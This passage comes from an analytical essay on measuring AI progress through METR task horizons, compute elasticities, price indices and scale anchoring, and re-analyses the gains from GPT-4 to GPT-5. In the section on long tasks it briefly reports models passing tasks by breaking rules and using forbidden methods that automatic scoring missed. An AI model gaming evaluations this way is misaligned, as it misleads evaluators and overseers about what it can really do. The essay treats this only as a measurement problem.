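With h for the horizon, t for the task's length and β for the steepness of the curve, the odds of success are

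success / failure = (h / t)^β

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a task in place of an opponent. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the AI model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons against release dates, which they had not used to estimate the horizons. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), or grew about 3.4-fold a year. The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's estimate together.

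The choice of a 50% threshold hardly affects the growth rate, because horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but still doubled every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) models an agent as having the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. Under this model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The measured gap at 80% is wider than the model predicts, which suggests that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. Nobody can check the 99% figure on this suite, because doing so would require a very large set of tasks with almost no faulty ones.

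### Whose hours

A task's length depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times, so a task horizon is closest to the time a skilled newcomer would take.

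If newcomers were slower by the same factor on every task, the choice of workers would multiply all horizons by that factor and leave their growth rate unchanged, but the factor can vary with task length. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come with time estimates for an engineer who already knows the code a little. METR's contractors tried six of these problems.

| Estimated length of the problem | Value used for the estimate | Contractors' average time |
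|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (four problems) | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| One to four hours (two problems) | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The longer problems take 31 times as long as the shorter ones according to the estimates, but four times as long according to the contractors' times. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the main suite. Six problems are a small sample, but the wider spread of the estimates probably explains much of the difference in doubling times. The models could have improved equally on both suites.

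Timing is also unreliable at both ends of the range. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Since only successes count towards a task's length, the lengths recorded for these tasks are probably too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that an expert's value replaces the measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later suite.

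### Too few long tasks

To measure a ten-hour horizon, METR needs many tasks that take people about ten hours, and these are expensive to build and time. The longest tasks in its suite take people about 30 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from trend fits. METR's chart ends with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. The series therefore has no dependable output figure for the strongest models that a growth accountant could use.

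Near the end of the range of task lengths, a few results can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a suite has 20 eight-hour tasks and a model passes 16, four of them by breaking the rules, for example by finding the expected answer. The evaluator can treat those four runs in three ways.

| Treatment of the four runs | Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 80% | 32 hours | 128 hours |
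| Leave them out | 75% | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Count them as failures | 60% | 12 hours | 18 hours |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Kwa and colleagues had already seen models use forbidden methods on one machine learning task, in ways the automatic scoring could not detect. The forbidden methods made no meaningful difference to their results, but they had many tasks longer than the horizons they were measuring.

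Eight runs on one task give much less information than single runs on eight tasks, because repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if runs were independent. The actual share was 83%.

The original fit also gives each model its own β, so passing more short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every short task it failed, its estimated horizon would be about 25% shorter, because the steeper curve would cross 50% at a shorter task length. A March 2026 METR research note found that using a single β for all models predicted results on held-out tasks better, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the improvement.

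### Why the horizon grows exponentially

One explanation for the exponential growth concerns people more than AI. As tasks get harder, the time a person needs rises much faster than the difficulty seems to. Someone may recall 7 × 8 in a second, need a minute for 37 × 48 and spend a week on a proof. Suppose that a person of ability a needs time

t = c × exp(d − a)

for a task of difficulty d, where c is a constant. If each year's models can handle tasks that are one step harder, the horizon will multiply by the same factor every year even though difficulty rises in equal steps.

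Two findings give this formula some support. Different people's times on the same task are roughly log-normal, so workers differ by factors rather than by a fixed number of minutes. The logarithm of a model's horizon also closely follows its plain score on METR's suite, and the horizon doubles with about every six points of score. A model that improves from 40% to 70% has therefore multiplied its horizon about 32-fold.

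Each doubling of the horizon adds about six points to the score because of how the suite is designed. Its tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is almost 17 doublings, so if the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each would contain about 6% of them. Adding more one-hour tasks would change the scores but should hardly change the horizons, which is an advantage of horizons over raw scores. However, growth is exponential only when measured in hours. On the same data, the score rises roughly linearly, and faster since about 2024.

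Treating task horizons as proportional to capability leads to strange conclusions. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the whole horizon of Opus 4.5, so one routine update would have advanced AI more than all earlier progress combined. The update was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. In Ord's model, it cut the chance of failing in each hour of human task time from 13% to 6%. The estimates are very uncertain for horizons this long, but any index that more than doubles in one step has the same problem.

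Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours for METR's contractors, using the same method as for AI systems. If capability were proportional to horizon, Opus 4.6 would be eight times as capable as a professional engineer. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5 hours artificially low, partly because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to other tasks. An AI system that succeeded at least half the time on every task that experts can do would have an infinite 50% horizon, though it need not be infinitely capable. A forecast that the horizon will reach infinity on some date may therefore mean only that the AI will by then succeed at least half the time on all those tasks.

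The best argument for taking hours at face value is that employers buy labour by the hour. If a model completes a two-hour task instead of a one-hour task, it saves twice the wages. The cost of running the model usually offsets little of that saving, since more than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would earn for the same task.

But this argument concerns the value of one task, while output depends on how much work a model can take on. A model with a one-hour horizon can do a hundred one-hour tasks in a day, and doubling its horizon adds only the work that comes in longer pieces. Someone also has to check the results, because half of them fail. Real work is often messier than METR's tasks, with unclear goals or mistakes that cannot be undone, for example. Each additional feature that made a task messier was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage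 points lower, although models improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. Hours are a reasonable unit for the size of task a model can take over, but doubling the horizon does not necessarily mean doubling capability.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Log hours would at least be an interval scale if task difficulty for AI rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's fit assumes. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

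Their curves predicted held-out results better on average by all 12 measures they used. For most individual models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the clearest gains were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The time people spend reading instructions may be part of the cause. If a person spends five minutes of a ten-minute task reading, the task's recorded length overstates how hard it is for a model that reads in seconds.

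They also calculated an ability score for each model that does not convert difficulty into time. After a simple rescaling, this score matched METR's log horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own improved fit. METR's straight line seems to average out the flat stretch, so METR's published horizons behave like a log-odds index for this set of tasks, labelled in hours. This may suit growth accounting better than a more accurate conversion to time, because accurate horizons would rise very quickly through the flat stretch, and a researcher who estimated the effect of compute there would overstate it for stronger models.

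### Compute and software

Ho and colleagues fitted their curve from the capability score C to the horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures and tested it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Because the formula exponentiates the score C, an error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by about 45%. The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

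With this formula, their average slope of 0.168 from the Llama models implies that a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.62% (3.69 × 0.168). The slope from Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.44%.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated this elasticity more directly. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, so that

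growth of horizon = elasticity × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

with all growth rates in logs. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found an elasticity of 0.454, which means that tenfold compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. One slope fitted both families well. The evidence is thin, though, because most of the horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, and the Llama measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones.

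The equation then gives algorithmic progress. Horizons that double every 207 days grow by 1.22 log units a year. Dividing by the elasticity of 0.454 gives 2.69 for effective compute. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 log units, and subtracting this leaves 1.19 for algorithmic progress, or about 3.3-fold a year. Using their own compute data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The interval is wide mostly because the calculation divides by a small and uncertain elasticity.

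The next table applies the same calculation to METR's long-run trend and its faster trend since 2023, again with compute growing 4.5-fold a year.

| Horizon doubles every | Elasticity | Share of growth from better methods | Compute-equivalent residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 0.454 | 44% | 3.3-fold a year |
| 207 days | 0.62 | 24% | 1.6-fold a year |
| 131 days | 0.454 | 65% | 16-fold a year |
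| 131 days | 0.62 | 52% | 5-fold a year |

Human working time is a natural unit for output, but dividing growth between compute and methods still requires estimating the slope on compute from a few families of models.

The same research also shows why the split can mislead forecasters. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute grew half as fast, in logs, the horizon would therefore grow half as fast, even though growth accounting credits only part of its growth to training compute. When they added researchers' labour as a second input, the same slowdown cut the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they forecast a one-month horizon in 2033, four years later than the trend alone suggests. These results leave out the possibility that AI systems take over the research.

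### From horizons to automated work

Doubling a horizon is worth more if a lot of work lies just beyond the old one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli uses this idea to turn horizons into the share of AI research that AI systems can do. The paper treats a model as able to do every research task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones. It also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, the pattern often used for large incomes:

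share of work still left to people = constant × h^(−k)

Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from how long humans take on 96 of METR's tasks. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If 40% of research hours were beyond current models, one doubling would leave 16% and a second would leave 6.5%.

This conversion does not require hours to be proportional to capability. If we replaced every time with its square root, the horizon would grow half as fast in logs, but k would double, so the share of automated work would not change. The horizon and the distribution of tasks only have to be measured in the same workers' hours.

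In Tadepalli's model, the feedback loop sustains itself on fixed hardware and a fixed number of researchers only if two returns both exceed one. The efficiency return compares the growth of research input with how fast models become cheaper to run on tasks they can already do. The capability return is

(k × software share of horizon growth × horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

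where σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. With horizon growth of 1.93 log units a year, a software share of 46%, σ of 0.61 and research input growing by 0.86, the capability return is about 3.45. The efficiency return is only 1.07, or 0.92 divided by 0.86.

Both returns exceed one in these central estimates, but both did so in only 49% of draws in simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the input ranges are choices. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

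The capability figure combines two periods. The 46% software share fits the slower trend since 2019, while the horizon growth of 1.93 is the faster rate since 2023. If compute grew at the same pace in both periods, the faster trend would imply a software share of about 65% and a capability return of about 4.9. This would strengthen the conclusion that efficiency is the bottleneck.

The estimate of k is a more serious weakness. METR chose its tasks to cover a wide range of lengths, and they are not a sample of AI researchers' daily work. If METR added more long tasks, k would fall and automation would seem slower, though research would not have changed. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, where k is 0.52, the capability return is still about 1.4 with the other inputs at their central values. A survey of how researchers divide their working hours between short and long tasks would be a better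 basis for k than METR's task list. The 50% horizon also probably overstates how much work people can stop doing, because a model that completes half of the tasks at its horizon has not automated them.

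## Money and life outcomes as anchors for a scale

Hours of skilled work measure the size of a task but not the value of finishing it. Anchoring tries to measure that value by tying an arbitrary score to an outcome that people already record, such as earnings. Economists who study children's skills began using anchors after they found that their conclusions changed with the scale used to score the tests.

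### Test scores and happiness

Suppose every child in group A scores 40 in kindergarten and 60 in third grade, while every child in group B scores 30 and then 45. All three scales below rank the children in the same order.

| Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 15 |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| −1,000 / score | 8.3 | 5.6 |

The gap grows on the first scale, stays constant on the second and shrinks on the third. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) applies order-preserving transformations to reading scores from two large American surveys. Plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap between black and white children in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in the other. A claim that one AI developer is pulling away from its rivals on a benchmark index may likewise depend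 on the choice of scale.

Averages are even less stable, because rescaling can change which group has the higher one. Surveys ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If we replace each person's happiness X with exp(X), the logarithm of a group's average becomes its original mean plus half its original variance, which is 1.0 for A and about 1.4 for B. Group B now has the higher average because it has more very happy people, and the exponential scale gives them more weight.

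Bond and Lang (2019) generalised this in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. They showed that the standard method cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average unless happiness has exactly the same spread in both. They then used plausible transformations to reverse the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

A growth accountant who compares the average capability of models released in two years faces the same problem if one year's models vary more in capability. Tracking only the best model each year avoids the problem, as long as a single ranking covers everything the accountant cares about.

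### Earnings as an anchor

Cunha and Heckman (2008), in *Formulating, Identifying and Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, estimated how much parents' investments at different ages add to a child's skills. Their production function resembles Solow's, with skill as the output and earlier skill and parental investment as the inputs. Because test scores have no natural unit, they estimated a common skill from several tests and its effect on adult outcomes, including log earnings. They could then express the effect of an investment as a percentage gain in adult earnings.

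Anchoring a scale to money or life outcomes still requires choosing an outcome and its units. The investment that raises earnings most may not raise school completion most, and dollars and log dollars rank people identically but space them differently. Unlike the choice between two test scales, this choice has a practical meaning, because readers can say whether dollars or percentages matter for their question.

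An accountant could anchor an AI index in the same way by estimating how much money models earn at each score. Like any other rescaling, this would change the growth rate but not the compute-equivalent residual. An anchor therefore helps estimate how much progress is worth, but not how much compute it saved.

The outcomes used as anchors also take time to appear. Cunha and Heckman could use surveys that followed children into adulthood, but a leading AI model may be replaced before its customers have reorganised their work around it. Its revenue then reflects how quickly firms adopt new tools as well as what the model can do.

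### Resetting the scale at every age

Children take different tests at different ages, so researchers often reset the skill scale each time. They set the average to zero and take the unit from one of that age's tests. Agostinelli and Wiswall (2016) examined this practice in *Identification of Dynamic Latent Factor Models*. In logs, a simple production function is

next skill = productivity + γ × current skill + δ × investment

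Setting the average score to zero at every age removes average growth from the data. The productivity term then has to cancel whatever investment added. If the unit also halves between two ages, later scores double, and so do the estimates of γ and δ. Agostinelli and Wiswall showed that common production functions already fix the scale after the first period, so each reset imposes an extra restriction. In their simulations, estimators that reset the scale were biased, but simpler ones without resets recovered the true parameters.

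An AI index that is re-based whenever new benchmarks arrive would have the same bias. On the imaginary index used earlier, the best model gains 16 points in a year, 10 from tenfold compute and 6 from better methods.

| Treatment of the scale in the second year | Measured gain | Slope used for tenfold compute | Score residual | Compute-equivalent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4-fold |
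| Best model reset to 100 each year | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0.1-fold |
| Unit 25% larger, old slope kept | 12.8 | 10 | 2.8 | 1.9-fold |
| Unit 25% larger, slope measured again | 12.8 | 8 | 4.8 | 4-fold |

In the second row, methods appear to have lost nine tenths of their efficiency. Epoch AI avoids this error because it refits old and new models together and holds two reference models fixed. The error in the third row is harder to rule out, because a point changes size from year to year if the link between old and new benchmarks drifts.

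In later work, Agostinelli and Wiswall could estimate changes in productivity by using tests that relate to skill in the same way at two ages. The AI equivalent is an old benchmark that measures the same thing for new models as it did for old ones. *The Price of Intelligence* links benchmark generations through ten anchor benchmarks. It could test nine of them for this property, and six worked differently for models from different release years. Leaked test questions in the training data would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between models from different years.

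### AI output in deflated dollars

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the output of the whole US AI sector. They use data centres' electricity consumption to estimate how many hours each type of chip ran, and multiply the hours by rental rates to get spending. Lacking good data, they assume half of the compute serves users (inference) and half goes to training and research. They then adjust each half for quality.

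| Growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 145% | 142% |
| Raw compute | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted training | 782% | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted total | 2,290% | 2,271% |

One estimate of growth in AI inference sorts models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracks the lowest price per token in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That price fell about 35-fold a year, but answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell 16-fold a year. Spending grew 2.45-fold in 2024, so quality-adjusted inference grew about 39-fold.

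The training half of the output measure uses the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated. The published figures match a 3.12-fold rise in raw compute multiplied by 2.83, the yearly gain from halving required compute every eight months. Dividing this output growth by the growth in raw compute therefore gives 2.83 again. Because the training half already includes a productivity residual from another study, it can't be evidence of how large the residual is.

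The total also depends on how the two halves are combined. Korinek and McKelvey weight the growth rates by spending shares, which gives a 23.9-fold rise in 2024. A Fisher index, which is standard in national accounts and which they use elsewhere in their paper, would give a rise of about 18.5-fold from the same numbers.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark performance and economic value is uncertain. If the quality gains had passed directly into final output, they would have added two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025, figures the paper offers only as an upper bound. Their price index also leaves out some progress because a new top tier enters it the month after the tier appears. The index therefore captures existing abilities getting cheaper but not the arrival of new ones.

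### The price of a fixed result

Most of the 39-fold growth in inference output comes from the 16-fold fall in price, and other estimates of that fall are often much smaller. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the cost of running a benchmark fell at a constant score between April 2024 and November 2025, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate was also about 5-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval includes no fall at all.

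The measured fall in price depended more on the choice of score than on the choice of benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Similarly, on ImageNet, methods saved more compute at higher accuracy. Deflating spending with a single rate therefore means choosing which buyers to describe, because buyers who need only a weak model have seen a much smaller price cut than those who need a strong one.

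Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and wrote longer answers. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant, the log-odds of price-efficient models on GPQA Diamond rose by 0.68 a year instead of 1.30. About half of the apparent progress in that group therefore came with higher spending per answer. An account based only on training compute would attribute that half to better methods. Among the seven models that set new records, controlling for cost made no difference, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time.

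*The Price of Intelligence* uses a regression across all models on sale to estimate how the price per token changed with capability held constant. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that follows each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price, so this index misses that gain.

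The yearly rate here also depends on the window. Half of the total fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, and there was no fall from January to July 2026. Starting one month later would lower the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. An earlier version of the study reported 0.73, but it included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source.

The scale matters at least as much. Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it cut the yearly fall in the price index from 0.75 to 0.35 under one treatment of measurement error and from 0.89 to 0.38 under another. Under the treatment the study had specified in advance, the fall shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. Bond and Lang's result therefore also applies to a price index, where a change that almost preserves the ranking can halve the estimated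 growth.

The next table applies four of these price measures to the 2.45-fold growth in inference spending in 2024. The last column divides the result by the 3.12-fold growth in raw compute. The measures cover different periods, and the first two are prices per token instead of per answer, so the comparison is only illustrative.

| What the price measure holds constant | Yearly fall in price | Growth of inference output | Growth of output per unit of compute |
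|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.07-fold | 2.6-fold | 0.84-fold |
| Estimated capability | 1.7-fold | 4.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Score on GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 13-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Performance tier | 16-fold | 39-fold | 12.5-fold |

With the same spending and the same chips, measured productivity either fell by 16% or rose 12.5-fold, depending on the output measure. Money has a natural unit, but before comparing models' prices, the accountant has to decide which models count as equally good. That requires a performance scale, which is the kind of scale money was meant to replace.

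### What a price includes

A falling price can reflect a thinner profit margin as well as better technology. If a company's costs rose from 50% of its price one year to 80% the next while the price fell 16-fold, its costs fell only 10-fold. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins stayed about the same, but admit that they have little information about them. If a company sold below cost to win customers, the price drop would overstate the improvement in technology even more.

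Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of competition by looking at open-weight models, which should sell near cost because any provider can run them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics problems. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. On the mathematics problems, prices fell 2.5 times as fast for all models as for open-weight models alone. Shrinking profit margins could account for much of the difference, though developers of closed models may also have improved faster.

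Even if prices tracked cost perfectly, they would not give a point of capability a stable value. In *The Price of Intelligence*, a model that was one standard deviation more capable cost about 3.5 times as much at the start of the study and 1.9 times as much at the end. With these prices as the anchor, the same gain on the index would be worth much less at the end. When the six suspect benchmarks are left out of the index, the value of capability rises over the period instead. So whether buyers came to pay more or less for capability depends on the index that the prices were supposed to anchor.

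Another problem with revenue is that many users pay nothing. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, a ratio of about 4% (they give 3%). They also point out that AI services often improve without a price change, so revenue can stay flat while output rises. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate includes free use because it starts from the compute that companies run, not what customers pay.

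### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed a measure in dollars that doesn't require a market price for AI output. METR gives an AI agent and people the same budget to work on the same optimisation problem, and compares how much each improves the result. Agents have tended to do better on small budgets and people on large ones. The measure, called the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which the two do equally well.

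METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Two leading contributors estimated the hours they had spent on six improvements. At $150 an hour, their estimates suggested that each 1% cut in training time cost roughly $2,500 of human work. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the problem, including the cost of experiments, and retimed their solutions to remove lucky runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300.

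The contest already has a fixed result, so it needs no benchmark index. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR showed by varying that cost.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120 and GPT-5.5's by 59. The two models also switch order between the first and second rows. METR considers the ranking roughly preserved, and the two horizons are close at $1,000. But a growth rate calculated from these horizons would mostly reflect the assumed human cost. METR thinks its human estimate is probably too low, partly because it leaves out the published research that some contributors built on.

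The horizon also ceases to exist if an agent beats people at every budget, because there is then no finite crossing point (METR, 2026). Some research work may already be close to this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight research problems. The model or expert chose the experiments and a fixed AI system wrote the code, so the test measured judgement about experiments, not programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' results with 2.3 times less compute on average (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. On problems like these, experts may catch up only at budgets far beyond any that researchers have tested.

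Jaffe and Sherburn measured progress in compute saved instead. The compute multiplier, the experts' compute divided by the model's compute for the same score, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In the same runs, the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures may differ because experts improve slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a large saving in compute.

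For cases where agents outperform humans at every budget, METR suggests a ratio: the cost of human work divided by the cost of the agent at a fixed score. This ratio remains defined however good agents become, but it is the same at every score only if human and agent costs differ by a constant factor. If agents save proportionally more on easy results than on hard ones, the accountant must again choose which result to compare costs at before measuring growth.

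## Re-analysis: how far the answer moves with the measure

The published growth rates differ in their output measure, but also in the models, years and slopes used to calculate them. To isolate the effect of the measure, we can keep one historical period fixed and change only the measure.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. The table compares the two models on several scales. The time horizons come from METR's January 2026 table. The accuracy figures are predictions from Ho and colleagues' formula. On their original index, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 (high setting) scores 2.65. The steeper benchmark is hypothetical, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a discrimination of 3.

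| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 125.8 | 150.0 | Up 24.2 points, or 19% |
| exp(ECI) | | | Up about 30 billion-fold |
| Original index | 1.60 | 2.65 | Up 1.05 units, or 66% |
| 50% task horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | Up 61-fold, or 5.9 doublings |
| Accuracy on WinoGrande (predicted) | 83% | 93% | Up 10 points |
| Error rate on WinoGrande (predicted) | 17% | 7% | Down 61% |
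| Log-odds on WinoGrande (predicted) | 1.60 | 2.65 | Up 1.05 |
| Accuracy on the steeper benchmark (predicted) | 6% | 61% | Up 55 points |

GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 in every row, and none of the growth figures is wrong. The 19% and 66% figures measure nearly the same gap on two versions of one index.

The timing of the progress also depends on the scale. On the original index, the halfway point between the two models is 2.13. OpenAI's o1-mini (high setting) scored 2.16 in September 2024, so half the progress took about 18 of the 29 months. If we convert index scores to hours with the curve that Ho and colleagues fitted from their index to the horizon, half the gain comes by an index score of 2.47, which o4-mini matched on its release in April 2025. On exp(ECI), half the gain comes within the last 0.7 index points before GPT-5.

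On a log scale, the index and the horizon agree fairly well. The fitted curve predicts horizons of 3.8 and 181 minutes for the two models, a 48-fold rise. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a gain of five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, a gain of 24.2 points would be 4.8 doublings, about one fewer than METR measured.

### The same stretch in effective compute

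Dividing each gain by a slope on compute gives the growth in effective compute. If actual compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it grew 38-fold over the 29 months. The last column shows the remaining growth in effective compute, which is attributed to better methods.

| Output | Source of the slope | Growth in effective compute | Compute-equivalent residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Regression across all models (6.5 points per log unit) | 41-fold | 1.04-fold a year |
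| Original index | Llama families (0.168) | 520-fold | 3.0-fold a year |
| Task horizon | Llama families, through the fitted curve (0.62) | 760-fold | 3.5-fold a year |
| Task horizon | Whitfill and colleagues (0.454) | 8,600-fold | 9.4-fold a year |

Replacing the index with the horizon, while keeping the Llama slope, raises the residual only from 3.0-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Keeping the horizon but taking the slope from Whitfill and colleagues raises it to 9.4-fold. On the two versions of the index, the contribution of methods ranges from almost nothing to a two-thirds cut in required compute every year, depending only on the slope.

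The choice between the two measures matters much less than the slope, as the theory predicts for measures that rank models in nearly the same way.

The compute input is uncertain too, because the 38-fold figure comes from a trend and OpenAI has not published either model's training compute. GPT-5 may lie well below the trend, since it used about a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, which came out a month earlier. If compute grew a fifth as much, 7.6-fold instead of 38-fold, every residual in the table would nearly double.

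### Published estimates of the residual

The next table lists published estimates by the result each holds fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite the last one, Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model. They also class the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues as covering the whole process.

| Result held fixed | Study | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
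| Pretraining loss | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 231 published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Pretraining loss | Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | None given |
| Task horizon | Whitfill and colleagues | METR's trend and two model families | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Benchmark index, most capable models | Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores and three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
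| Benchmark index, best methods | Ho and colleagues | The same scores and families | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Whole process of building a model | Ho's 2026 estimate | As cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 10-fold | None given |

The central estimates differ almost fivefold, but any rate between threefold and sixfold a year lies inside all four ranges. The table therefore can't show that the choice of output changes the residual.

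There is still good reason to expect some difference, because pretraining loss doesn't capture gains made after pretraining. The pretraining records also end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, while the benchmark scores run into 2025. Comparing the 2.7-fold and sixfold figures therefore mixes the effect of the measure with the effect of two more years.

We can see how much the data matter by comparing estimates that use the same output measure. Ho and colleagues calculated the residual on their index six times, once for each combination of a Llama family's slope and a definition of the frontier.

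| Source of the slope | Most capable models | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |

Changing the definition of the frontier multiplies the estimate by at most 1.6, while changing the Llama family multiplies it by 5 to 7.5. The pretraining estimate and the central index estimate differ by a factor of about 2.2, which is less than the difference between two model families on a single index.

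The intervals are also too narrow. Ho and colleagues derived them from the scatter in the trend of b, the quality of methods, and treated each family's slope as exact. Each slope is estimated from four models, so including its error would widen the intervals.

### The break of April 2024

The choice of scale affects measured acceleration more than it affects the residual. On a logarithmic scale, growth in the task horizon accelerates only when the doubling time falls. Kwa and colleagues found that it fell in 2024 from about seven months to four, a 1.75-fold increase in pace.

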